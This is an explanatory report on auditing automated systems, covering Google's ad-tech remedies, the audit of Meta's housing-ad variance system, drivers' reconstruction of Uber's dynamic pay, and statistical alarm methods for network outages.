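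A public notice can partly substitute for a version field, since advertisers learn from it when to compare prices before and after. How well this works depends heavily on what counts as "material". If Google treated a 1 percent price increase as too small to announce, twelve such increases would raise prices by nearly 13 percent without any notice. A monitor could detect this by running last year's auction rules on a small random share of searches and comparing the prices.

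The other case concerns the tools that sell adverts on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled on remedies in September 2026. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she refused to make Google sell AdX or publish the code for the final step of its auction, but accepted most of the proposed conduct rules. AdX must send its bids in real time to rival ad servers and work with Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google also agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work and to give competitors and customers more data.

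The live bids may be more useful for oversight than the description of the auction. They reach software that Google does not control, so a publisher can keep its own record and compare it with Google's. Published code would have shown the auction's rules, though not which version ran in a given auction. In its post-trial brief, Google offered to give publishers data about the final step instead of publishing the code. With enough of this data, a publisher could work out whether the auction favours AdX, but probably not why.

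A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years. The government had wanted rules to stop Google from regaining its advantage by, for example, delaying rivals' messages, altering the information they receive or changing its algorithms. An outsider would struggle to prove that Google had done any of these things. A rival whose bids arrive late sees only that it is losing more auctions, whereas a monitor with access to Google's servers could measure the delay. Google said it would give the monitor access to data, technology and employees.

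The two sides still dispute how much of this the monitor will get. On 2 October 2026 they filed a joint draft of the final judgment, with their rival wordings in brackets. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) lists the monitor's authority, the rights to data and the deadlines among the open points. Brinkema had not signed the draft when Rijo wrote on 6 October, so no appeal had altered the remedies. Google announced in *Our remedies proposal in the DOJ ad tech case* (2025) that it would appeal against the finding on its publisher tools, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the government might challenge the court's refusal to order a breakup.

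The draft covers only display adverts on the open web. It excludes adverts in apps, on social media and on internet-connected televisions, and it does not apply to DV360, Google's buying platform for large advertisers. Connected television alone accounts for 41.6 percent of the spending in the ANA benchmark. For purchases the draft does not cover, an advertiser will still depend on whatever logs the platforms agree to share.

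## Housing adverts on Meta: an audit by sample and a test from outside

An advertiser with good logs can find out where an advert ran, when, and at what price, but not who never saw it. People who never see an advert for a flat won't complain, because they don't know that others saw it. In the United States, where the law forbids discrimination in housing, a court settlement required Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to measure this gap for its housing adverts and keep it small. A consulting firm checked Meta's figures, and academics later tested the system without Meta's help. The case involves AI because Meta uses machine learning to choose who sees each advert.

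### The settlement and the system Meta built

A landlord who advertises a flat to everyone in a city may still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software shows the advert more often to people it predicts will respond. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced the first method for separating this effect from the advertiser's choices in a 2019 study. Journalists and civil-rights auditors had also reported discrimination in Meta's adverts, and Reuters (2022) dates the first complaints to 2016.

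The US government sued Meta in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. According to the Justice Department's public case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who received housing adverts. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of 115,054 dollars, the legal maximum. It also withdrew a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

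The system works by changing bids. Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf, and Imana and colleagues give the formula that ranks adverts competing for the same person's attention:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Suppose a landlord's bid is 5 dollars a click, Meta estimates a 2 percent chance that a particular man will click, and the quality score adds 2 cents. The total is 12 cents, so a rival advert with a total of 13 cents wins. If men have seen too little of the landlord's advert so far, the system might multiply the bid by 1.2, which raises the total to 14 cents, and the landlord's advert wins.

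A learned model decides whether to adjust each bid up or down. It receives the latest measurement of the gap and a numerical summary of the person, but not that person's race or sex. The advertiser never learns about the adjustment, so the remedy also relies on unseen decisions.

### Variance and coverage

The settlement measures the gap as *variance*, which here has nothing to do with the statistical term of that name. Meta compares two sets of percentages. One describes the *eligible audience*, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The other describes the people who received the housing advert. For each advert:

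variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is 50 percent men and 50 percent women, and 40 percent of the advert's impressions go to men and 60 percent to women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 percent. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to remove the gap. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race, using four racial groups: White, Hispanic, African American and other.

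The eligible shares weight people by how many adverts they usually see. If 1,000 eligible men each saw 300 adverts last month and 1,000 eligible women each saw 200, men make up 60 percent of the eligible audience. A housing advert whose views were split equally between men and women would then have a variance of 10 percent.

*Coverage* is the share of adverts that stay within a chosen limit:

coverage = adverts with variance at or below the limit / all adverts counted

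The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for the share of adverts whose variance must stay within 5 percent and within 10 percent. They set separate targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions and for those with more than 1,000, and raised them in stages during 2023. The final targets still allow 43 percent of adverts with at least 300 impressions to exceed a 5 percent variance by race, and about 20 percent to exceed 10 percent by any amount.

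The 10 percent limit is also loose for small groups. Suppose African Americans make up 13 percent of the eligible audience but receive 3 percent of the impressions, and every other group receives at least its share. The variance is 10 percent, so the advert meets the limit, even though African Americans receive less than a quarter of the impressions that would match their share of the audience.

### From the sample to the reviewer's table

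Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's figures. Meta proposed the firm, and the Justice Department consented. Imana and colleagues note that Meta also paid for the work. The fullest account of the method is in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the October edition of a report it issued every few months.

Each day an advert runs, Meta draws a random sample of the people eligible to see it, aiming for 6,000. Meta keeps the complete list only briefly because of storage limits, so nobody can later compare the sample with it.

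Meta takes sex from people's profiles. It doesn't record race, so it estimates race from surname and postal area with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each group, the method multiplies the share of people with the surname who belong to the group by the share of the group who live in the area. Suppose 40 percent of people with a surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and Black Americans are three times as likely as White Americans to live in an area. The products are in the ratio 1.2 to 0.6, so a person with that surname who lives in that area has a 67 percent probability of being Black. Meta assigns someone to a group when the probability exceeds 50 percent.

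Meta then adds random noise to the totals for each racial group, a technique called *differential privacy*, so that no one can work out an individual's estimated race. If the noise would make a count negative, Meta records zero.

Guidehouse receives a table with one row per advert, showing the eligible and delivered impressions for each group and Meta's variance figures. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from the totals, works out coverage and compares the result with Meta's report. It has no records of individual impressions.

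These are the results for adverts with at least 300 impressions, in percent:

| Measure | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 86.3 |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 64.0 |

Meta met every target in all three periods, including those for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. In the last period, 68.8 percent of these adverts were within the 5 percent limit for race, against a target of 61.0 percent. The margins by which Meta beat its targets grew from the first period of 2024 to the second on every measure except sex at the 10 percent limit, where they shrank slightly.

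### What a difference of zero proves

In October 2024, Guidehouse's coverage figures differed from Meta's by 0.0 percent on all eight measures, as expected when two firms apply the same formula to the same totals. The agreement shows that Meta did the sums correctly and that its published percentages match the rows in its table.

It doesn't show that the rows are right. Suppose men and women are equally eligible for an advert, men receive 35 percent of its impressions, and a counting fault makes Meta's table show 45 percent. Both firms would calculate a variance of 5 percent when the true figure is 15, and the difference between them would still be zero. (The matching records at the Hornsdale battery had the same weakness, since they all relied on one registered figure.)

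The June 2024 report contains a real example. Guidehouse explained that Meta's calculation had left out some housing adverts that advertisers had also tagged as another type, such as credit or employment. The comparison still showed differences of zero because both calculations omitted the same adverts. Guidehouse then added the missing adverts and found that Meta still met the targets.

### Testing with invented users

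Guidehouse also ran a more informative check using *synthetic data*. It invented 10 million users with surnames, postal areas and sexes, and assigned them to 10,000 imaginary housing adverts running over ten days. Meta then put the data through its software 30 times. Since Guidehouse had the complete data, it could compare Meta's samples with the whole audience, which nobody can do for real adverts.

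The sampling software did well. White users made up 56.29 percent of the invented audience and 56.31 percent of Meta's samples. Guidehouse's and Meta's counts for each racial group differed by about 0.02 percent at most. But Guidehouse used the same estimation method as Meta, so their agreement is no evidence that the estimates match people's real race. A test with invented users also can't reveal a fault in how Meta counts the adverts that real people see.

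An earlier round of this test led to the discovery that Meta's live sampling software was returning too few people. In the March 2024 edition, Guidehouse reports that questions about the synthetic results prompted Meta to look more closely at the software. From 24 November to 31 December 2023, only 89.8 percent of samples reached three quarters of the requested size. An automatic alert was supposed to go off if more than 1 percent fell short within a day, but Guidehouse credits the synthetic test with the discovery.

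Nobody had sampling data from before 24 November. Guidehouse assumed that the software had performed much the same since the reporting period began on 1 September. If so, the fault lasted at least 137 days, until Meta replaced the software on 16 January 2024. The fault probably had little effect on the results, since more than 99.7 percent of samples in the period with data still contained at least 385 people.

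The synthetic data also showed how much the privacy noise could affect the results. In June 2023, Guidehouse found that 54.2 percent of the invented adverts had a variance by race of 5 percent or less without noise, but only 32.9 percent did with it. Noise usually makes the two sets of percentages look less alike, and nearly a third of those adverts were within one percentage point of the limit. With more realistic invented data in October 2024, the noise raised coverage slightly, from 53.5 to 54.1 percent. The effect on a single advert is less predictable. One had a measured variance of 3.1 percent in one run and 14.1 percent in another, although its delivery had not changed.

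The cutoff for assigning race also affects coverage. When Guidehouse raised it from 50 to 60 percent and left out the noise, coverage at the 5 percent limit was 1.9 points lower than in Meta's runs. In late 2023 Meta met the corresponding target by 2.0 points, so a similar shift in the real figures would have left it barely above the target.

### Sampling error at 385 and at 6,000

Guidehouse treats 385 people as an adequate sample because that number gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a group that makes up half the audience, the margin is:

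1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The margin of error in the eligible share is 5.0 points with a sample of 385 people and 1.3 points with 6,000. When there are only two groups, an error of 5 points in that share can change the variance by 5 points. With 385 people, an advert with a true variance of 7 percent might therefore have a measured variance anywhere from 2 to 12 percent, which could be below both limits, between them or above both. With 6,000 people the range is roughly 5.7 to 8.3 percent, so the advert would be correctly placed between the limits.

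So a sample of 385 is standard for an opinion poll but poorly suited to deciding whether a single advert is within 5 percent. Even the margin of error for 6,000 is a little too low, because people who see many adverts count for more. If the standard deviation of the number of adverts people see equals the average, a sample of 6,000 is about as precise as one of 3,000 equally weighted people, and the margin grows to 1.8 points.

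Coverage is more reliable than the variance of any one advert, because it combines many adverts and an advert that runs for several days is sampled several times. In the October 2024 test, sampling lowered Meta's coverage by about 0.6 points at the 5 percent limit and hardly changed it at 10 percent. Small samples were rare by then, as about 99.5 percent of real adverts had more than 385 people in every daily sample.

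Guidehouse made a worst-case calculation to allow for the remaining problems. It counted an advert as a failure if its sample was seriously inadequate, or if its total impressions differed by more than 20 percent between the table's columns for sex and for race. Coverage by race at the 10 percent limit fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on known gaps in the data, though the calculation can't account for errors that nobody had noticed.

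### A test with paired adverts

Unlike the reviewer, Imana and colleagues bought adverts, and they ran each one once with the system and once without it. Meta applies the system to any advert that the advertiser declares as housing, so the researchers declared one copy of each advert as housing and left the other undeclared. None of the adverts was actually for housing, because leaving a housing advert undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. Two adverts, for a hair product and golf, were likely to attract a particular group. The other four were for universities, insurance and finance.

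Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an advert, but not their race. The researchers therefore built audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They chose Black voters from one set of regions and White voters from another, so the region of each impression revealed the viewer's race. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women.

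Six adverts were each tested for race and for sex on three audiences, making 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the copies averaged about 1,500 impressions. The two copies in a pair went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other.

Variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs without the system. With the system, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15 of them. The system had less to correct by sex, because that variance was below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs even without it.

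The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the results of all the adverts run with the system. This is somewhat circular, since adverts will usually be close to their own average. But they also checked how many of the uploaded voters Meta had matched to real accounts. The matched audience was about 43 percent Black, close to the 42 percent estimated from the adverts, so the main finding seems sound.

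On average, the system also reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8 percent and raised the cost per thousand people reached by 12 percent. The exact increase could be different elsewhere, because the copies faced different competing bids and all the audiences came from one state. Guidehouse's reviews could not have found the increase in cost, because Meta's table contains no costs.

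Higher costs were avoidable. The researchers split 20 dollars equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in each group than one campaign run with Meta's system. A landlord could not do the same, because the settlement bars targeting options based on race or sex for housing adverts. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the race estimates it already makes.

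Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where the court's targets did not apply. When the researchers declared their hair-product advert as housing, about 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55 to 60 percent when they declared it as a job or credit advert, and 60 to 65 percent when they made no declaration. This part of the test used one advert on three audiences, so it is weaker evidence than the housing result, but it suggests that the system changed delivery much less where nobody had set or checked a target.

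### How Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone

The targets are based on impressions, not the number of people reached. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the impressions, so the variance is zero when the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring how many different people in each group saw the advert.

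Coverage also gives an advert with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined nearly 33,000 political adverts on Meta, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race lets 19 percent of adverts with more than 1,000 impressions exceed the 10 percent limit. Those exceptions would account for about 19 percent of impressions if they were chosen at random, and 79 percent if they were the largest adverts.

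Nothing suggests that Meta neglected large adverts in this way. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was slightly higher for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group, though this is little evidence about the few with a million. Guidehouse could settle the question by reporting what share of all impressions came from adverts within the limit. It already has the data, because Meta's table includes each advert's impressions.

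Finally, Meta can reduce variance by *levelling down*, which means giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. Suppose an advert for an evenly split audience reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each. If Meta cuts the number of women to 400, the variance falls from 10 percent to zero, but 200 fewer women see the advert and no more men do. In four of the six paired tests of the hair-product advert, both groups the researchers compared shrank when the system was on. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the total number of impressions not fall.

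Whether these are faults depends on what the system was for. Cormican (2022), in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, a post on Meta's site for developers, says the aim is to make the audience that sees a housing advert more closely resemble the audience eligible for it. By that standard, the paired adverts show success. The Justice Department went further in January 2023, saying it would ensure the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery". A target that lets two adverts in five exceed 5 percent variance by race cannot guarantee that. Nor does a woman looking for a flat gain anything if the variance falls only because fewer men see the advert.

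Guidehouse's defence is that its task was to verify agreed targets, not redesign them. The agreement provided for sampled audiences and privacy noise, and Guidehouse found the 50 percent cutoff consistent with academic and regulatory practice. These are fair answers to a complaint about Guidehouse's review, but they do not address the criticism of the targets.

The two sides also disagree about the noise. Meta says it prevents anyone from identifying individuals in the totals. Imana and colleagues reply that anyone who knows a person's surname and postal area can make the same estimate of race, because the method is public. They also write that Meta did not tell the reviewer, Guidehouse, how strong the noise was. But Guidehouse states that the agreement defines the noise settings, so it probably knew them even though the public does not. The researchers' stronger, practical point is that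 if Guidehouse had run its own test adverts and found a discrepancy, Meta could have attributed it to the noise.

### When court oversight was due to end

The settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta had to report every four months until then, and five full reporting periods ended between September 2024 and that date. No Guidehouse report on any of them appears to be public. The latest report on the Justice Department's page is from October 2024. Guidehouse updated it that December, and the department last updated the page in January 2025.

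There also seems to be no public notice that the court extended the oversight or formally closed the case, so the oversight most likely expired. Housing adverts remained a special category on Meta afterwards. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, compared the 28 June and 1 August versions of Meta's help page on such adverts and found only two modified sentences. But Meta could turn off the bid adjustments while keeping the category and its targeting limits, and an advertiser would see no difference on the screen.

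Outside groups may also find it harder to get information from the government. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says the Justice and housing departments refused to share discrimination data with the Alliance for the first time since the series began in 1996. Complaints would be a poor guide anyway, because people are unlikely to complain about adverts they never saw.

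Repeating the paired test would be a better way to find out whether the system still works, and researchers could do it without Meta's permission or data. The 18 pairs that measured race ran for one day each and had a total advertising budget of 720 dollars. If declaring an advert as housing no longer changed who saw it, researchers would have strong evidence that Meta had switched off or weakened the system.

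## Ride-hailing: reconstructing pay and dispatch from drivers' own records

Outsiders could test Meta's system because anyone can buy an advert there and see which regions its viewers live in. Ride-hailing passengers can't learn what drivers earn by booking trips, but drivers in Britain and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled such copies from 258 British Uber drivers to study how their pay changed after Uber changed how it sets prices.

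### One trip and two prices

When someone requests a ride, software must find a driver within seconds, and the nearest one is not always the best choice. Suppose Anna and Ben request rides at the same moment and two drivers are free. The first driver is two minutes from Anna and three from Ben, while the second is four minutes from Anna and nine from Ben. Giving Anna the nearest driver makes the two passengers wait 11 minutes in total, while sending the first driver to Ben and the second to Anna reduces the total to seven. A program that minimises total waiting would choose the second arrangement, and Anna would see only that her car took four minutes.

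A real dispatch system can use many other factors, and drivers have to guess what they are. At a workshop Binns and colleagues held with 15 drivers, one driver wondered whether the system was ignoring drivers who had just turned down two trips.

Uber used to calculate British fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20 percent and later 25. This was ordinary automation that a driver could check with a calculator. Under *dynamic pricing*, which Uber introduced in London in early 2023 and across the UK by that summer, software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It uses the route, the time, the probability that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop in* (2025) describes the new system as using machine learning, but even if Uber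 had written the rules by hand, drivers would find them just as hard to check.

Suppose a passenger pays £20 and the driver receives £13. The driver sees the £13 before accepting and the passenger sees the £20, but neither sees that Uber keeps £7. Uber bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024, it began to show drivers its average share for each week, but not its share of each trip. Even drivers who knew the split on all their own trips could not tell whether other drivers were getting better offers.

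### Assembling the data

A *data subject access request* is a legal way for people to obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made the requests with the drivers' written permission. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The researchers removed names and replaced driver numbers with codes before combining the records. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

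The files had no trip identifier, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their timestamps. In February 2022, a field called "original fare" stopped showing what passengers had paid, and it began to show it again a year later. Drivers and passengers confirmed what the field meant before and after this gap. Because of the gap, the study has no figures for Uber's share in the year just before dynamic pricing.

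These records are better evidence than screenshots because they come from Uber's own systems. Drivers can also partly check them, since they know when they worked and what reached their bank accounts.

### Pay and waiting time

Hourly pay depends on which hours count. A British employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. The table gives the study's main results, without deducting drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance.

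| Measure | Before | After | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, all available time | £22.20 | £19.06 | Years before and after February 2023 |
| Pay per hour, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | Same |
| Pay per hour, 114 drivers active throughout | £18.52 | £17.07 | Same |
| Uber's share of fares, mean | 25% | 25% | Before February 2022; after February 2023 |
| Uber's share of fares, median | 25% | 29% | Same |
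| Uber's revenue after driver pay, per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 | January 2020 to February 2022; March 2023 to October 2024 |

The first two rows are adjusted for inflation. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of available time that Uber paid for, which fell from about 60 to 53 percent. Pay for each hour that Uber counts fell 3 percent, while pay for each available hour fell 14 percent, so most of the loss came from longer waits between trips. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

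These figures imply that weekly waiting time rose from 16 hours to about 21 for a driver with 24 paid hours a week. Binns and colleagues put the rise at over an hour a week since 2022, which looks low compared with their own pay figures. They also adjust pay with the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than Britain's main consumer price index. Using the main index might eliminate the 3 percent fall, but most of the 14 percent fall would remain.

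An average across all drivers can change because different people are driving. Comparing only the 114 drivers with records for the whole two years avoids this problem, and 93 of them earned less per hour after the change. Binns and colleagues say hourly pay fell more in this group than across all drivers, but the group's fall was £1.45, less than half the £3.14 for all drivers. They could still be right if the group's figures aren't adjusted for inflation, which is unclear from the paper.

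The study also tested whether old pay patterns could predict new ones, by training models on one year's trips and scoring them on a later year's. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience much less useful. This is their weakest result, because a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. If the new pricing had overturned the old patterns, those models should have scored badly too. A change in the data, such as the altered fare field, may explain part of the −54 score.

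### Uber's share and Uber's reply

The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) reports that Uber's commission rose from around 25 to 29 percent, without mentioning that this is the median. Uber replied, in the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, that its average share across a week had been stable for several years. Both can be right, because the median can rise while the average stays the same. If Uber keeps 29, 29, 29, 31 and 7 percent on five trips, the median is 29 and the mean is 25. In the real data, Uber kept more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips.

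Uber can also keep more money while its mean share of fares stays the same. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. If Uber takes 25 percent of each fare, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 10 percent of the £10 fare and 40 percent of the £40 fare, its mean share is still 25 percent, but it keeps £17. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did take a larger share of higher fares, and they use this to explain why its revenue after driver pay rose by 38 percent per hour on trips. Some of that rise may be inflation, since the paper doesn't mention adjusting this figure for it and prices rose considerably between the two periods.

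Uber and the researchers also calculate the share differently. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and outside charges, such as London's congestion charge, from its share before working out the weekly figure in the app. The researchers did not subtract them, partly because Uber's files don't link these costs to particular trips.

Uber said that it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false". It also said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that UK drivers took home more than a billion pounds in the first quarter of 2025, up on the year before. But total earnings can grow while hourly pay falls. If drivers work 10 percent more hours at 5 percent less per hour, the total rises by 4.5 percent. Uber could respond to the claims much better by publishing average pay per available hour for all its UK drivers, since it knows when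 each of them is logged in.

### Drivers outside the sample, and other changes in 2023

The 258 drivers volunteered for the study and are about one in 400 of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The study used only data that Uber sent from October 2023 onwards, after the change, so some drivers may have signed up because their pay had fallen. If half of all long-serving drivers lost out and half gained, but the losers were about four and a half times as likely to volunteer, losers would make up 82 percent of the sample, the share the study found. Binns and colleagues point out that their sample resembles the wider workforce in sex and, less closely, in age, but this is little evidence that it resembles other drivers in how their pay changed.

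The bias could also run the other way, because the group of 114 includes only people who kept driving for the whole two years and so leaves out drivers who quit because of low pay.

Confounding, where something else changed at the same time, is at least as serious a problem. Drivers at the workshop complained of an influx of new drivers. If passengers wanted the same number of trips and drivers' available hours rose by 13 percent, the paid share of those hours would fall from 60 to 53 percent even if pricing stayed the same. Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. They do attribute the varying split of fares to dynamic pricing, which is reasonable because the old share was fixed.

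Even the starting date is uncertain. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page for drivers who want to join a legal claim, says that Uber made its UK commissions variable in 2022. If so, the study's "before" year for pay already included part of the change. The drivers' files can't be used to check this because of the missing fares.

Uber launched dynamic pricing at different times in different cities, so an analyst could partly separate its effect from other causes by comparing cities. If hourly pay fell that spring by £3 in London and by £2 in cities still on the old system, dynamic pricing would more plausibly account for the £1 difference than for the whole £3. The analyst would need each city's launch date, which Uber has not published, and records from more drivers outside London.

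Pooled records can show that some drivers fared better than others, but they rarely show which rule caused the difference. The 21 drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. The software may reward drivers for accepting trips, or these drivers may have spent less time waiting. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". The TUC, which represents British trade unions, argues that dynamic pay works by continually testing what workers will accept.

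The clearest test of personalised pay would compare what two drivers were offered for the same trip. The study's records would rarely allow this, because if one driver in the study turned a trip down, the chance that the next driver offered it was also in the study would be only about 1 in 400. Uber could make the comparison for every trip.

### Suspended accounts and lost shifts

Drivers are far more likely to notice software blocking their account than offering them a pound too little. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, complaints from 171 French drivers led to an investigation of automatic suspensions between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when low ratings persisted. The Dutch data-protection authority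 found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, and the fine followed in August 2026. The drivers complained within about two years of the earliest incidents, but the fine took about six more years.

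*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 court ruling in Bologna against the food-delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo's system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A log that recorded missed shifts but not the reasons for them would not have revealed this fault.

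### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted rules for automated systems that manage gig workers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers have the right to be informed about these systems, to have a person review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing for Human Rights Watch, add that only a person may decide to suspend or fire a worker, and that platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing the systems.

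The rule on suspensions requires a person to approve each one before it takes effect, which is practical because suspensions are much rarer than trip offers. The rule will achieve little if that person approves them by habit. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own accounts from one US state, but a regulator could compare them with the results of a platform's reviews. If a platform's reviewers confirmed 99 suspensions out of 100, the regulator would have good reason to reopen a random sample.

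Human review of a single trip would not reveal the patterns in the Uber study, because a £13 offer can look fair until someone compares it with thousands of others. Consultation may help more, since representatives could ask for data on hourly pay and waiting times before and after a change. The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private channel to communicate with each other, which could help them pool their records.

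Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of it into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. France was still drafting its law. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU platform work directive* (2026) reports that Germany had published no draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill.

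Until those laws take effect, workers elsewhere in the EU can use data-protection law, which was the basis for both the Dutch fine and the drivers' data requests. Britain has left the EU, so the directive will not cover the drivers in the Oxford study, but some may benefit from a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (Richardson, 2026) reports the claimants' estimate that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The drivers' records cannot show what they would have earned under the old system, so the court will have to decide that in order to assess the estimate.

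## Network failures at Amazon and Optus: what automatic alarms catch

The Oxford study of Uber drivers needed years of pay records to detect a change. Operators of telephone networks and cloud-computing services have to find faults within minutes, so they rely heavily on automatic alarms. Two large failures tested such alarms in 2025, one at the Australian phone company Optus in September and the other at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, in October. AWS engineers started work almost immediately, while Optus took more than 13 hours to realise that people could not reach the emergency services. Optus engineers had carried out the wrong procedure and conventional automation had failed at AWS, so neither failure resulted from a machine-learning decision.

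### Baselines and thresholds

An alarm of this kind needs a *baseline*, the behaviour expected when all is well, and a *threshold*, the limit beyond which a reading sets off the alarm. Suppose a phone network normally has 200 failed calls in each five-minute period, with a standard deviation of 20. A common threshold is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 260. If the readings follow a bell curve, a healthy network exceeds 260 about once in 740 readings, or once every two and a half days.

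One false alarm every two and a half days is tolerable, but operators watch many measurements at once. With 1,000 measurements, they would get about 390 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces this to about nine a day.

With the higher threshold, small faults take much longer to detect. Suppose a fault raises the average number of failed calls from 200 to 220, a shift of one standard deviation. If the threshold is 260, each reading has a 2.3 percent chance of setting off the alarm, so detecting the fault takes about 44 readings on average, or 3 hours and 40 minutes. Raising the threshold to 280 increases the average to two and a half days.

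A simple threshold is slow here because it judges each reading separately. Twenty readings of 225 in a row would be strong evidence of a fault, even though none of them is close to 260. The *cumulative-sum test* adds up such small excesses. Let x be the distance of the latest reading above the baseline, in standard deviations. After each reading, the software updates a running total S:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

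The total starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a limit, typically 5. The allowance k is usually 0.5. On a healthy network x averages zero, so subtracting k tends to lower the total. The total can't fall below zero, so a quiet week can't mask a later fault.

Suppose the readings after the fault begins are 215, 230, 205, 240, 225, 235, 210 and 230. The total after each reading is 0.25, 1.25, 1, 2.5, 3.25, 4.5, 4.5 and 5.5, so the alarm goes off at the eighth reading, after 40 minutes. The table compares the average number of readings each method needs to detect lasting shifts of different sizes.

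| Rise in the average | Three-standard-deviation threshold | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, limit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 740 | 930 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 161 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 | 4 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.2 | 2 |

The cumulative sum is better at detecting small, lasting faults and gives slightly fewer false alarms. The simple threshold detects large, sudden faults a little faster, so it makes sense to run both.

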